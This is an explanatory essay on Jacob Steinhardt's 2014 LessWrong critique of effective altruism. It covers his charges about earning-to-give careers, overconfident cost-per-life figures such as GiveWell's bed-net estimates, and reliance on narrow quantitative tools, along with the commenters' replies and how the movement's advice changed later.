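# Jacob Steinhardt's 2014 essay "Another Critique of Effective Altruism"

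## What was the essay, and what was it responding to?

*Another Critique of Effective Altruism* is a short essay that Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at Stanford, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 January 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and Steinhardt wrote as one of its members. He thought the movement settled too quickly on familiar options, made confident claims based on thin research, and relied on a few quantitative tools that miss much of what matters. He discusses careers, cost-per-life figures and methods. He says little about which causes deserve priority and nothing about risks from AI, which he later worked on.

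### The movement at the start of 2014

In August 2013 GiveWell, one of the effective altruism movement's main organisations, called the movement "nascent". GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes a short list of recommended charities and the reasoning behind it. Its blog post *Effective altruism* (2013), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, defines the idea as trying to do "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour". From this definition, Karnofsky concluded that effective altruists should be open to working on any cause, whatever they cared about beforehand. They should also treat all their beliefs as open to debate and consider unconventional ways of doing good, including jobs in business.

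GiveWell most often heard the opposite advice, to choose a cause it felt passionate about. The columnist David Brooks had raised a similar worry about careers. He wrote that someone who picks a job for the sake of a distant, abstract good may end up caring about humanity in general and not about the people nearby.

Two other organisations came out of Oxford. *Lessons of effective altruism*, a scholarly review of books by the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, traces one of the movement's beginnings to research on cost-effectiveness that MacAskill and Toby Ord started there as philosophy graduate students. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give 10 per cent of their income. MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the number of hours in a working life.

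80,000 Hours did much to popularise earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. MacAskill made the case to graduates in "To Save the World, Don't Get a Job at a Charity", where he pointed them to Wall Street. The essay is included in the *EA Handbook*, a collection of the movement's essays.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, is the best count of the movement from that year. It began collecting answers in May 2014 and reached 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had estimated that there were one to two thousand worldwide, so the survey may have covered a large share of them. Of the 628 who gave a career plan, 214 (34.1 per cent) were aiming to earn to give. Many were not yet giving much. Among non-students on this path, the median donation in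 2013 was about $1,845, roughly twice the median for all non-students in the sample.

The three charities that the most respondents supported were GiveWell recommendations: the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets; the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections; and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early nonprofit working on risks from advanced AI, came fourth.

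Steinhardt posted the essay on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and one of the places where effective altruists argued with one another. Hurford and colleagues found that 255 of their 813 survey respondents, about 31 per cent, had first heard of effective altruism there, more than from any other source. They warned that this figure is probably too high, because they had advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Even if the true share was much lower, Steinhardt could expect many of the people he was criticising to read the essay when he posted it in January 2014.

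### Kuhn's critique of December 2013

Steinhardt was answering a critique that Ben Kuhn, another member, had posted on the same site a month earlier. Kuhn ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard. In his critique, he tried the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "hypothetical apostasy" on effective altruism. In this exercise, a person makes the strongest arguments they can against one of their own firmest beliefs.

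Kuhn (2013), in *A critique of effective altruism*, accused the movement of "pretending to actually try". He argued that effective altruists knew the difference between looking for the best action and taking the first respectable one that came to mind, but assumed that knowing this was enough. Many still picked something acceptable by the movement's standards and stopped thinking. They donated to global health because it was the only field with enough data, which doesn't show that money does the most good there. They could not explain why the Gates Foundation, which also cares about results and has far more money, had left such good opportunities to them. They demanded rigour of charities but chose their own careers on gut feeling, and their norms did little to stop a would-be poet from deciding that poetry was the best way to help the world. Kuhn also complained that effective altruists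 had made little progress on population ethics (how to value the creation of new lives) and had not studied earlier movements that failed, such as communism. He thought they came from too narrow a range of backgrounds and were letting discussion in their Facebook group decline. He traced most of these problems to a lack of interest in how social movements go wrong, and proposed adding self-awareness to the movement's principles.

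*A critique of effective altruism* was milder than the exercise called for. In a note added to the LessWrong copy, Kuhn conceded to several commenters that it was not quite an apostasy, because he had decided that moderate and plausible criticisms would be more useful. Other members replied in December with posts defending "pretending to try". One member argued that a healthy movement needs room for casual members as well as driven ones.

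Steinhardt welcomed the self-examination in Kuhn's essay but thought it "did not attack some of the most serious issues". He does not say which items on Kuhn's list he considered minor, so his reason has to be inferred by comparing the two essays. Much of Kuhn's list concerns effective altruism as a group: who belongs to it, how its members talk, and whether it will still be able to change its views when it is larger. Steinhardt is concerned with what an individual member does when choosing a job, repeating a figure or comparing two ways to help.

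Kuhn and Steinhardt both complain that people stop at the first acceptable answer, but they differ more sharply over the movement's methods. Kuhn credited effective altruists with "extraordinary rigor" in recommending charities and wanted them to be as rigorous elsewhere. Steinhardt doubted that the methods themselves were good enough, and that problem could remain even if the movement became as self-aware as Kuhn wished.

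### How Steinhardt framed his essay

Steinhardt cross-posted the essay from his own blog to LessWrong, where it has 29 points from readers' votes and about 109 comments. A copy on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, has the same date and 6 points, but someone must have added it years later and backdated it, because in December 2021 Kuhn wondered why the essay was not on the Forum. Kuhn also remarked that Steinhardt had identified "more real and persistent problems" than he himself had.

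Steinhardt opens by calling the critique short and incomplete, for lack of time, and says that he looked for arguments that would make readers "feel uncomfortable and defensive". Kuhn had tried to prevent that reaction by suggesting that readers imagine the effective altruist being criticized was a friend. An essay written to provoke tends to state its claims more strongly than its evidence allows, and some of the replies criticized Steinhardt's for this.

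Steinhardt wrote that many "exemplary" effective altruists were mostly immune to the problems he described. He thought GiveWell's blog in particular did a very good job of warning against focusing too much on default options and relying on a few tools, but he did not extend that praise to its handling of overconfident claims. He said he would ignore these exceptions for the rest of the essay. He also advised newcomers to read two GiveWell posts before his critique. These were Karnofsky's definition of effective altruism and its sequel, *Excited altruism*, in which GiveWell (2013) replied to critics who feared that people who choose a cause by calculation will never be fully committed to it.

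Steinhardt writes as an effective altruist himself, asking why there are not more "of us" at start-ups and what it would take "if we want to be taken seriously as a movement". He takes for granted that effective altruists ought to do as much good as they can, but questions whether they go about it well.

He makes three charges:

- Effective altruists concentrate too much on "tried and true" options, above all earning to give, and so both do less good than they could and fail to discover better options.
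- They make confident claims, often about how cheaply a donor can save a life, without doing enough background research.
- They depend on a small set of quantitative tools, and therefore undervalue whatever is hard to count, including flow-through effects, the indirect and later results of an action.

In Steinhardt's account, these share an unspoken message that "simple, shallow analyses" are enough for choosing a high-impact career or charity. He doubts that anyone believes this explicitly, but thinks it shows in people's arguments and actions.

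Steinhardt's concession that many effective altruists are careful is fair to his fellow members, but it makes his claim hard to test. The claim is about how common shallow analysis is, and he gives no estimate of that. An effective altruist who denies holding the beliefs he describes does not contradict him, and neither does an example of a careful one. People's conduct alone will not settle the question either. A graduate who joins a bank in order to donate may have copied the nearest example or may have compared a dozen careers first, and the survey's 34.1 per cent would include both. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask how many alternatives people had considered, whether they knew where their cost-per-life figures came from, and what would have changed their minds.

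Steinhardt had no such data and doesn't claim to. He writes of "a common pattern I see", of "my intuition", and of how things "can appear to an outside observer". He had watched the movement from within, so his impressions are some evidence, but a reader who had spent time with different effective altruists could reasonably be unpersuaded. The separate charges are easier to check, because readers can test a published figure for errors and can still read the career advice from 2013.

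### The discussion on LessWrong

The most substantial replies in the thread under *Another Critique of Effective Altruism* came from insiders. The writer of the longest complained that it was unclear whom Steinhardt was criticising. He or she thought that the movement's mainstream already accepted many of Steinhardt's points, and that some of the others ignored comparative advantage, the principle that each person should do the work they are relatively best at and leave the rest to others. Another commenter dismissed the essay as a "fifty Stalins" critique, after the joke about a dissident whose only complaint about the regime is that it needs more Stalins. A commenter had already made a version of this joke about Kuhn's essay. It is a little unfair to Steinhardt, who even suggested that effective altruists might be doing less good than ordinary altruists.

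Much of the rest of the discussion strayed from the essay. One commenter cited a MIRI-related estimate of eight lives saved per dollar as another example of overconfidence, which led to a bad-tempered dispute over whether the quotation was fair. A remark that donors should think about the marginal effect of their choices led to arguments about whether voting is rational and whether the same reasoning would excuse buying drugs from a murderous gang. Commenters also discussed at length whether effective altruists should have children, a subject Steinhardt had not mentioned. The commenter who raised it was objecting to a passage by Kuhn.

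## Did effective altruists settle too early on familiar careers and charities?

The commenters who kept to the essay's subject argued a good deal about careers, because Steinhardt's main example of a "tried and true" option was earning to give. He called it admirable, but complained in *Another Critique of Effective Altruism* that people treated it as the answer, when it should be a baseline that other plans have to beat.

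The two usual ways to earn to give are finance and software, and Steinhardt thought both were too easy to find and to stay in. Students apply for these jobs much as they applied to university. Those who do reasonably well can expect promotions and raises, and their salary is a constant sign of success. Steinhardt thought this led people to stop looking before they found something better, since the better options are often less obvious and less certain. He didn't think it made the work itself bad.

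This also limits what the movement can learn. If ten effective altruists all go into banking, the eleventh can learn a lot from them about banking but very little about other careers.

### Evidence that people took the easy path

Steinhardt's only statistic is that one in six Yale graduates go into finance and consulting, far more than planned to when they arrived at college. He gives no source, but the number is credible and may be low. Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs Hired More Yale Graduates This Year Than Any Other Company* reported that 16.6 per cent of the class of 2014 went into financial services alone. For the class of 2018, Zhao (2019) reported 17.4 per cent in financial services and 13.3 per cent in consulting, nearly a third combined.

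Steinhardt's intuition was that fewer graduates would take these jobs in an ideal society, even if those who did commonly gave generously. A commenter pointed out that not all of the actual graduates in these jobs give generously, so the figure doesn't show whether one more person should go into banking in order to donate. The commenter is right, because a country could have too many bankers and still gain from one more who gives away half of their salary. The figure also describes Yale graduates, few of whom were effective altruists. At most, it is evidence that a well-marked career path attracts able people who had not planned to take it.

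Better evidence came two months later from a survey that 80,000 Hours (2014) ran of its users. The survey opened on 7 January, two days after Steinhardt posted the essay, and had 206 responses within a month. About 24 per cent of respondents planned to earn to give, compared with 37 per cent of those who said that 80,000 Hours had changed their career plans. Finance was about twice as common in this second group as among all respondents, while academia was less common, at 3 per cent compared with 16 per cent. 80,000 Hours inferred that it was causing people to take finance jobs and was not encouraging many to enter academia. However, the second group had only sixty-odd people, so the 3 per cent in academia was about two people.

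Among all respondents, though, 16 per cent chose academia, compared with 9 per cent each for finance and software engineering. *2014 survey of effective altruists* gives these figures and announced the survey that Hurford and colleagues later analysed. Hurford and colleagues counted 166 people aiming for research, including academia, and 214 who planned to earn to give. Effective altruists therefore knew about academia, but the movement's career advice seems to have been steering people away from it.

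### Had the movement already accepted this?

The writer of the longest reply cited 80,000 Hours' *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option* as evidence that the mainstream already agreed with Steinhardt. In that article, 80,000 Hours denied ever having said that earning to give was typically the way to have the most impact, and said it had claimed only that earning to give was probably better than a typical non-profit job.

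The baseline argument was not new in January 2014. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst, had already quoted MacAskill using the same word as Steinhardt. In *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*, he reported MacAskill as saying that people put too much emphasis on earning to give as the "best" option and not as the "baseline" option. But Sinick wrote the piece because the stronger view had caught on among effective altruists despite what MacAskill said.

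80,000 Hours (2015) later accepted some of the blame for that, admitting that it had led with earning to give "very heavily as a marketing strategy" and had once believed that at least a large proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. Its earlier denial may have accurately described what it had published, but it poorly reflected what readers had understood.

The same commenter illustrated the objection about comparative advantage with a person who has a family and a full-time job and already gives 10 per cent. Such a person may have no good reason to quit and search for the next great idea, and can pay specialists to search instead. The commenter was earning to give and knew others doing the same. They all accepted the baseline argument, and some had concluded that earning to give was the best option for them.

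This is a good defence of those people, but a weaker one for a student who has applied only to banks and has nothing to compare banking with. Young people usually have to try, or at least investigate, several things to find their comparative advantage, so on this point the principle supports Steinhardt.

Other commenters disputed Steinhardt's claim that finance was secure. One said that investment banking has a huge attrition rate and that careers there are "short and brutal". Another said that bankers and consultants burn out because the work offers them little besides pay. If so, Steinhardt was wrong that these careers are secure, but he could still be right that they are easy to apply for, which is what a final-year student sees.

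High attrition is also a problem for earning to give. MacAskill, as Sinick quotes him, argued for Wall Street careers by assuming that a banker would earn over $10 million in a lifetime and could pay for two charity workers by giving away half. Sinick replied that only about 1 per cent of Americans earn around $500,000 a year. He thought that most people able to earn that much could plausibly use their skills to achieve more than two or three average charity workers.

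### Start-ups and academia

Steinhardt asked why more effective altruists did not work at start-ups such as 23andMe, Coursera, Quora and Stripe. He answered that such jobs take more work to find, and that employees often can't tell whether they are doing any good and may soon be out of a job. Academia has similar drawbacks. An academic risks dismissal every five years or so, moves often, has few readers, and may wait many years to learn whether the work mattered. Steinhardt also had in mind careers that nobody had created yet, and asked who would be the next GiveWell, meaning the next people to change how everyone thinks about altruism.

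In the longest reply, a commenter saw no sign that effective altruists were avoiding start-ups. The commenter was about to join one, and 80,000 Hours had published articles encouraging people to found them. But the commenter thought Steinhardt had a valid criticism, which many did not take seriously enough, if he meant that people should join start-ups for the good their products do.

One commenter argued that if finance and software are both safe and lucrative, some riskier career should pay even better on average, and a committed donor should not mind the risk. Steinhardt agreed, but said his point was about doing good directly by "producing a socially valuable product".

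One commenter, who had recently chosen a computer science job, objected that most start-ups fail and that many of the others, such as Snapchat and Instagram, solve minor problems for fairly rich people. The commenter added that serious problems usually need more resources than a start-up has. The failure rate alone doesn't refute Steinhardt, who had conceded that most start-ups achieve little. The average can still be high if one in a hundred does an enormous amount of good. But Steinhardt didn't estimate that average, and the complaint about minor problems applies to successful start-ups too.

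The same commenter noted that dozens of people apply for each tenure-track academic post, so any one applicant is unlikely to get it, and the winner is probably not much better than the runner-up. Another commenter called academia the textbook example of a career that people choose because it is familiar, and couldn't see its value to an effective altruist, since people enter it for fame rather than money.

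Steinhardt answered that the goal was "direct impact by doing high-impact research", and that donating money was one particularly straightforward way to do good. Asked for examples, he named his own field, artificial intelligence, along with bioinstrumentation, neuroscience, materials science, synthetic biology and political science. He added that the choice of problem within a field often matters more than the field. His reply addresses the point about money but not the one about familiarity, because academia is one of the most familiar careers to a doctoral student. Steinhardt had also admitted that his suggestion might be self-serving.

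### Would someone else have done the job?

A commenter whom others in the thread call James raised a more general problem with doing good directly. If he takes a job at a good organisation, he will probably displace another applicant, whereas giving it money probably won't displace another donor.

For example, suppose a charity has one vacancy. The best applicant would do work worth $100,000 a year to it, and the runner-up would do work worth $90,000 for the same salary. By taking the job, the best applicant makes the charity only $10,000 a year better off. If she instead went into software and donated $30,000 a year that the charity would not otherwise have received, she would add three times as much, even though her donation is worth less than a third of the work she would have done there.

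The result depends heavily on the value of the runner-up's work. If it were worth only $50,000, she would add $50,000 by taking the job, which is more than the donation. The result also depends on whether the charity would hire anyone else. If the runner-up's work is worth $90,000 but the post has a 25 per cent chance of staying empty without her, she adds on average a quarter of $100,000 plus three-quarters of $10,000. That comes to $32,500, slightly more than the donation.

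80,000 Hours had popularised the displacement argument, but it came to accept both of these limits. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), its co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote that skilled jobs often go unfilled and that the top candidate is often much better than the next. He added that a rejected candidate may do good elsewhere, and that the person who took the job can claim part of the credit. Todd still thought people do less good in a job than they appear to, but said that nobody knows how much less. He apologised for the "misleadingly simple" version of the argument that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, and feared that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own.

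The argument is weakest when there is no vacancy to fill, and Steinhardt cared most about such cases. Someone who starts a new kind of organisation has no runner-up who would have started it instead. In the example, the founder would add the full $100,000, but only if the project worked. With a one in five chance of success, the expected gain is $20,000, which is less than the donation, so a founder needs better odds or a larger gain. Stripe and Coursera, the established companies that Steinhardt named, fit his argument less well because they had other applicants.

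Research falls somewhere in between. One commenter suggested that if Louis Pasteur had died as a child, someone else would have made his discoveries a little later. In that case, a scientist only makes the result arrive sooner. Another replied that truly rare talent is different, and that mathematicians would have struggled for a very long time to prove the Poincaré conjecture without Grigori Perelman.

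Donors can displace one another too. Todd argued that a gift of 30 per cent or more of someone's income would very likely not have happened otherwise, because so few people give that much. Whoever took the donor's well-paid job instead would probably not have donated, but the charity might still have received the money from someone else. Sinick thought that other funders often step in. GiveWell had found that straightforward immunisation work was already largely funded, and 114 billionaires had promised to give away at least half of their wealth. If another donor would have supplied half of the $30,000, the gift adds only $15,000, and the job being compared with it needs a much smaller advantage to do more good.

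### Familiar charities

Steinhardt said that effective altruists also favoured "tried and true" places to give, but all his examples were careers. One commenter thought a better example was that GiveWell and Giving What We Can had focused almost entirely on global health and poverty. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had suspected from the beginning that the best causes lay elsewhere, yet GiveWell did not mention this on its top-charity pages from 2008 to 2012.

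Hurford and colleagues later found a similar gap between interests and donations. In their sample, 579 people supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risks. But 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and only 77 to MIRI. This fits Steinhardt's charge, though supporters of other causes may have looked for charities and found none they trusted.

### Career advice after 2014

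By July 2015 the advice had moved closer to Steinhardt's view. Four people at 80,000 Hours estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers ranged from 10 to 20 per cent. They thought most should go into policy, valuable research, entrepreneurship or direct work for effective organisations.

Their reasons were mostly about money. Effective altruist organisations were reporting that they needed talented people more than money, and the foundation Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Steinhardt's argument was instead about how people search for jobs. 80,000 Hours recommended Kuhn's discussion of the subject and did not mention Steinhardt, so there is no evidence that his essay caused the change. 80,000 Hours still suggested consulting, one of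 the two careers in Steinhardt's Yale example, to graduates who had no idea what to do, as a way to gain skills and contacts.

Some effective altruists thought the correction went too far. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, proposed that the share earning to give should be closer to 50 per cent, and perhaps as high as 80. The share seems to have fallen instead. In 2022, 10.2 per cent of surveyed effective altruists named earning to give as their main career strategy, and in 2024, 15 per cent did, behind research at 18.5 per cent. The 2014 figure of 34.1 per cent is not strictly comparable, because the later surveys offered more options, including "still deciding".

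80,000 Hours still presents earning to give as a career option. Its site had a guide called *Why and how to earn to give* in 2025. The 2026 version, *Earning to give*, tells readers that this is not typically the best way to make an impact but is worth considering. 80,000 Hours recommends that readers use earning to give as "a measurable baseline" by estimating how much they could donate from the best-paid harmless job that suits them, working out how much good that would do, and then looking for something better.

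Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, a Google engineer who, with his wife, gave about $2 million to charity over 13 years. He left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics early. 80,000 Hours is less sure about trying to become extremely rich in order to donate. It once featured Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. In its April 2026 list of careers, 80,000 Hours put AI-related jobs first and listed earning to give under "Other top paths", next to founding new organisations.

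## Were their figures overconfident, and what did the figures leave out?

Steinhardt's second charge was that effective altruists estimated how much good a donation does with more confidence than their research justified. Anyone who wants to use earning to give as a baseline needs such an estimate. In *Another Critique of Effective Altruism*, he called the movement's history "littered with over-confident claims". His main examples were three figures for the cost of saving a life: $200 from Peter Singer, some hundreds of dollars from Giving What We Can for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, and $1,600 from GiveWell for the Against Malaria Foundation.

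### Singer, VillageReach and deworming

Steinhardt wrote that Singer claimed in 2009 that $200 could save a life, and that by 2011 this figure had turned out to be completely wrong. A commenter objected that Singer doesn't endorse the figure in his 2009 book, *The Life You Can Save*, and criticises charities there for optimistic estimates. Another commenter thought Singer certainly sounded as if he endorsed it in "The Singer Solution to World Poverty". The first commenter agreed, but pointed out that this was a newspaper article from 1999.

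GiveWell (2017) quotes what appears to be the disputed passage from the book. In it, the writer mentions a campaign's claim that a $10 bed net saves a life, and remarks that "GiveWell's job wouldn't be so hard" if people could accept such figures. In his complaint about careless quoting, Steinhardt therefore seems to have got the author right but the decade wrong.

His dates better fit the case of VillageReach, a charity that works to increase vaccination rates. VillageReach had estimated that its pilot project saved lives for less than $200 each. GiveWell ranked the charity first at the end of 2009 and reassessed the project in 2011. GiveWell had written in 2009 that its own assumptions were so conservative that donors could reasonably expect to save lives for under $1,000 each, and a commenter cited this as another example of overconfidence.

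GiveWell (2012) later described what it had missed. VillageReach had almost eliminated shortages at clinics in 2006, but a significant amount of data was missing for nearly half of that year, so the evidence of very low shortages covered only about six months. GiveWell thought the key chart held up fairly well, but said the full data might have led it to ask whether VillageReach could repeat the result in new provinces with less hands-on management. This case supports Steinhardt better than the Singer example does, because GiveWell had presented its estimate as cautious.

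Steinhardt called the estimate for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative flawed but did not explain why. GiveWell had found major errors in an official cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming, the treatment this charity provides, and built its own model from a corrected version. If Giving What We Can had relied on the official estimate, its figure would have contained the same errors, but Steinhardt did not say whether it had relied on that estimate.

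### The price of a life saved with bed nets

The Against Malaria Foundation figure is the easiest to check. In a review later updated, GiveWell (2011) estimated that saving a child's life cost about $1,600, at $5.15 for each additional net, or roughly 310 nets per life.

GiveWell's 2012 figure was too low, but the charity's own was far lower. The charity's website gave a cost of $100 per life, or 20 nets at $5 each. When a reader asked about this under GiveWell's *Update on Against Malaria Foundation’s costs*, the charity's founder, Rob Mather, gave a new range of $100 to $500. He thought GiveWell's figure was too high because it counted only children under five, included distribution costs and assumed that nets lasted just 2.2 years. He calculated that correcting the first two points brought the cost down to $1,055. Karnofsky replied that even if nets also lasted twice as long, the cost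 would be $527.50, still outside Mather's range.

Jonah Sinick found the problem when GiveWell asked him to look for mistakes in its work. GiveWell assumed that protecting 1,000 children under five for a year saved 5.53 lives. In most of the countries where the charity might work, malaria killed only 2 to 3 of every 1,000 young children each year, so nets there could not save as many lives as GiveWell assumed, even if they prevented every malaria death.

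GiveWell's *Revisiting the case for insecticide-treated nets (ITNs)* (2012) recounts that the first rough calculations suggested the true cost might be five to ten times higher. GiveWell then noticed that the studies behind its figure had measured deaths from all causes. Nets seemed to prevent some deaths that doctors would not classify as malaria, which explained most of the gap. But the studies dated from the 1990s, and child mortality in the relevant countries had since fallen by about 30 per cent. If nets prevent a fixed share of deaths, they now save 30 per cent fewer lives for the same money, which raises the cost per life saved from $1,600 to about $2,300 ($1,600 divided by 0.7).

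GiveWell published the new figure in *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012) and warned that such estimates "should not be taken literally". A commenter on Steinhardt's essay quoted a later GiveWell figure of about $3,400. GiveWell removed AMF from its top list in late 2013, although it did so because AMF had limited room for more funding. Steinhardt was right about GiveWell's figure, which had more than doubled in about two years.

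Later estimates are higher again. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for grants made to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024, and $3,500 to $4,500 for the other three top charities. GiveWell's largest grant so far is $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives an expected 67,000 deaths averted by that grant, or about $4,100 each.

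GiveWell also now publishes more about the uncertainty in its estimates. For the Congo grant, the 75th-percentile estimate of cost-effectiveness is nearly four times the 25th. For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell gives a range of $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved.

Some of the rise reflects changes in the world. As fewer children die, each net saves fewer lives, and GiveWell generally expects the cost to keep increasing. But a charity evaluator's lowest cost estimates are also likely to be too low for a statistical reason. Suppose ten charities each really save a life for $3,000, and an evaluator's estimates for them range from $1,500 to $6,000. The evaluator will recommend the charity with the $1,500 estimate, and further research will probably raise that figure. This happens even if the errors are random and everyone has worked carefully. A donor who repeats the lowest estimate without allowing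 for this bias will be overconfident.

Commenters disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought it was no great problem, because even pessimistic estimates leave a strong case for giving. A student replying elsewhere in the thread wanted an absolute figure to decide how much to give. If $5 saved a life, the student would be horrified by a $10 sandwich, but at a billion dollars a life, being frugal would have little point. The figure also matters for choosing a career. If saving a life costs $3,400 rather than $1,600, donations from a given salary would save less than half as many lives, and other jobs would look better in comparison.

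### Do charities differ by a factor of 1,000?

Steinhardt also disliked the claim that some charities are 1,000 times as effective as others. He thought it reflected how bad the worst charities are more than how good the best are. The writer of the longest reply defended the claim as good publicity, said that a factor of 10 or 100 would still be significant, and believed that the best organisations were much better than the merely good ones.

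Two invented groups of charities show what the dispute turns on. The numbers are units of good done per $1,000.

| | Worst | Fourth | Middle | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |

In both groups the best charity is 1,000 times as effective as the worst. A donor who switches from the middle charity to the best does about 1.7 times as much good in group A, but 200 times as much in group B. Steinhardt's interpretation fits A and the commenter's fits B. We can't tell from the ratio alone which interpretation is correct, so Steinhardt was right that it isn't very helpful by itself. But he had no more evidence than the commenter about the charities in the middle, so he had no good reason to say that the ratio mainly reflects how ineffective the worst charities are.

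People still make the claim. One for the World's *The Most Effective Charities to Donate to in 2026* opens with the line that some donations can have "100–1000x more impact", which omits what they are being compared with.

### Eight lives per dollar

The most extreme figure in the thread was eight lives per dollar. The commenter who cited it had taken it from a critic's website, where the claim was about donations to MIRI and was attributed to Anna Salamon. The number came from a 2009 talk by Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Someone who had watched the recording reported that her slide gave about 800 lives per $100 of funding.

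One of her defenders argued that she had been estimating the value of a "positive singularity", meaning a good outcome from the arrival of superhuman AI. MIRI studied only one way of achieving that, so her calculation did not estimate the value of a dollar given to MIRI. Another pointed out that she had told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. But the same commenter thought the estimate was nowhere near as robust as she went on to suggest.

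Salamon herself then replied that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that her estimate of what a donation could achieve was lower, "though still high". She would no longer say that a particular calculation was robust.

A critic called the original a travesty of a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guessed quantities to get an order of magnitude. Such estimates can be far off because the errors multiply too. If six guesses are each three times too high, the result is 729 times too high. The dispute over MIRI affects whether the critic quoted Salamon fairly, but it doesn't make the number much more reliable, since the uncertainty is just as great if the money goes to someone else.

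### Was it enough to rely on GiveWell?

Steinhardt considered weak background research a worse problem than careless numbers. He described a pattern in which an effective altruist makes a bold claim and, when pressed, offers a rule of thumb and says that "estimation is the best we have", which ends the conversation even when some fairly easy reading would answer the question. He asked why more effective altruists had not taken a course on global security, learned about health in poor countries, or studied how DARPA (the US military's research agency) funds projects. He thought it could look to an outsider as if they preferred speculation because it was more fun.

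Steinhardt gave no example of such a conversation, as a commenter complained five years later. But some readers recognised themselves in the criticism. One said that most effective altruists, themselves included, had spent little time learning about the major organisations working on global poverty, such as the World Health Organization, and that a person could be an expert on effective altruism and know almost nothing about other charities. Another reader decided to take a course on global security and health and asked for recommendations.

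The longest reply argued that donors could leave the research to GiveWell, because someone working in their spare time will struggle to do better than several full-time analysts. This is sensible for a donor choosing among health charities, since GiveWell's work on the Congo grant was far beyond what most donors could do. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, its researchers compared child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. They also interviewed local clinicians and hired an outside researcher to repeat the analysis.

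The reply is less convincing for Steinhardt's other examples. People who made bold claims about global security or DARPA could not have been deferring to GiveWell, whose list covered health charities. Donors who do defer are still responsible for repeating the warnings that come with a figure.

It also makes the evaluator's mistakes more expensive. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and was formerly called Open Philanthropy, now relies on GiveWell's recommendations for much of its health funding. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would commit $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. Sinick's discovery in 2012 shows why someone still has to check the inputs.

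### What the numbers left out

Steinhardt thought that even an accurate estimate could mislead if it covered only part of the good an action does. His third criticism was that effective altruists relied on scientific studies, economic reports and Fermi estimates, and so gave too little weight to an organisation's competence and the strength of its people. He also thought they focused too much on money, when the greatest need was often for someone to do groundwork that nobody else was doing.

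Above all, he thought that quantitative estimates tended to ignore flow-through effects. His example was that less disease in poor countries might eventually make the whole world more secure. He admitted that this is hard to quantify but believed that "human and cultural intuition" could take it into account reasonably well.

In the longest reply, a commenter asked how Steinhardt knew this and told him to follow his own advice about preferring research to speculation. The objection is strong, because Steinhardt offers no case in which intuition predicted an indirect effect and later events confirmed it. Such cases would be hard to find. Indirect effects are slow and have many causes, so people rarely learn whether their intuitions were right. This makes it as hard to train good intuitions about these effects as it is to measure them.

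Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended explicit estimates. He argued that when people write their assumptions as numbers, others can challenge each one, whereas a list of pros and cons can leave the strength of each point vague. He added that training people to use formal probabilities had made them more accurate in forecasting tournaments.

A sceptical commenter asked for examples of successes from effective altruism and struggled to think of any. Shulman answered that people cannot avoid comparing how much good charities do per dollar. If an employer will match a donation to charity A but not to charity B, a donor with $100 can send $200 to A or $100 to B, and should choose B only if each dollar does more than twice as much good there. Anyone who chooses between them has made a judgment about that ratio, whether or not they wrote it down. Shulman accepted that people should also give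 confidence intervals and explain how noisy their inputs are.

His argument shows that donors need to judge how much better one option is than another, but not that they need a dollar figure for each. The donor in the example only has to decide whether B is more than twice as good, and several rough considerations might be enough for that. The longest reply favors statements such as "approximately ten times better" over figures like $3,400.47, which people tend to take too seriously.

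GiveWell's experience supports Shulman's claim that explicit estimates expose errors. Sinick could spot the problem with bed nets only because GiveWell had published the figure 0.00553, and GiveWell cited this as a good reason to make such estimates. The correction did not change GiveWell's decision, since the charity stayed in first place. More recently, though, GiveWell found that the share of infants in Congo sleeping under a net fell from over 80 per cent just after a distribution to about 50 per cent two years later. That finding helped persuade GiveWell to pay for more frequent distributions in up to five provinces.

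In a smaller example from the thread, a commenter suggested that a good judge might do more for the world than a banker who donates, through benefits that are hard to count. A second tried to estimate these benefits by adding the cost of prison to the prisoner's lost output and multiplying by the number of people the judge keeps out of jail. A third immediately pointed out that the formula left out any benefit of prisons, so it implied that the best policy would be to abolish them. The estimate was poor, but writing out the formula had made the mistake easy to find.

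Estimates can also include indirect, or "flow-through", effects. In July 2013 Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2013), that saving lives in poor countries has a larger economic effect than people think, because some survivors may emigrate and become far more productive. He also told Steinhardt's readers that several organisations had begun studying flow-through effects, including GiveWell through its GiveWell Labs project.

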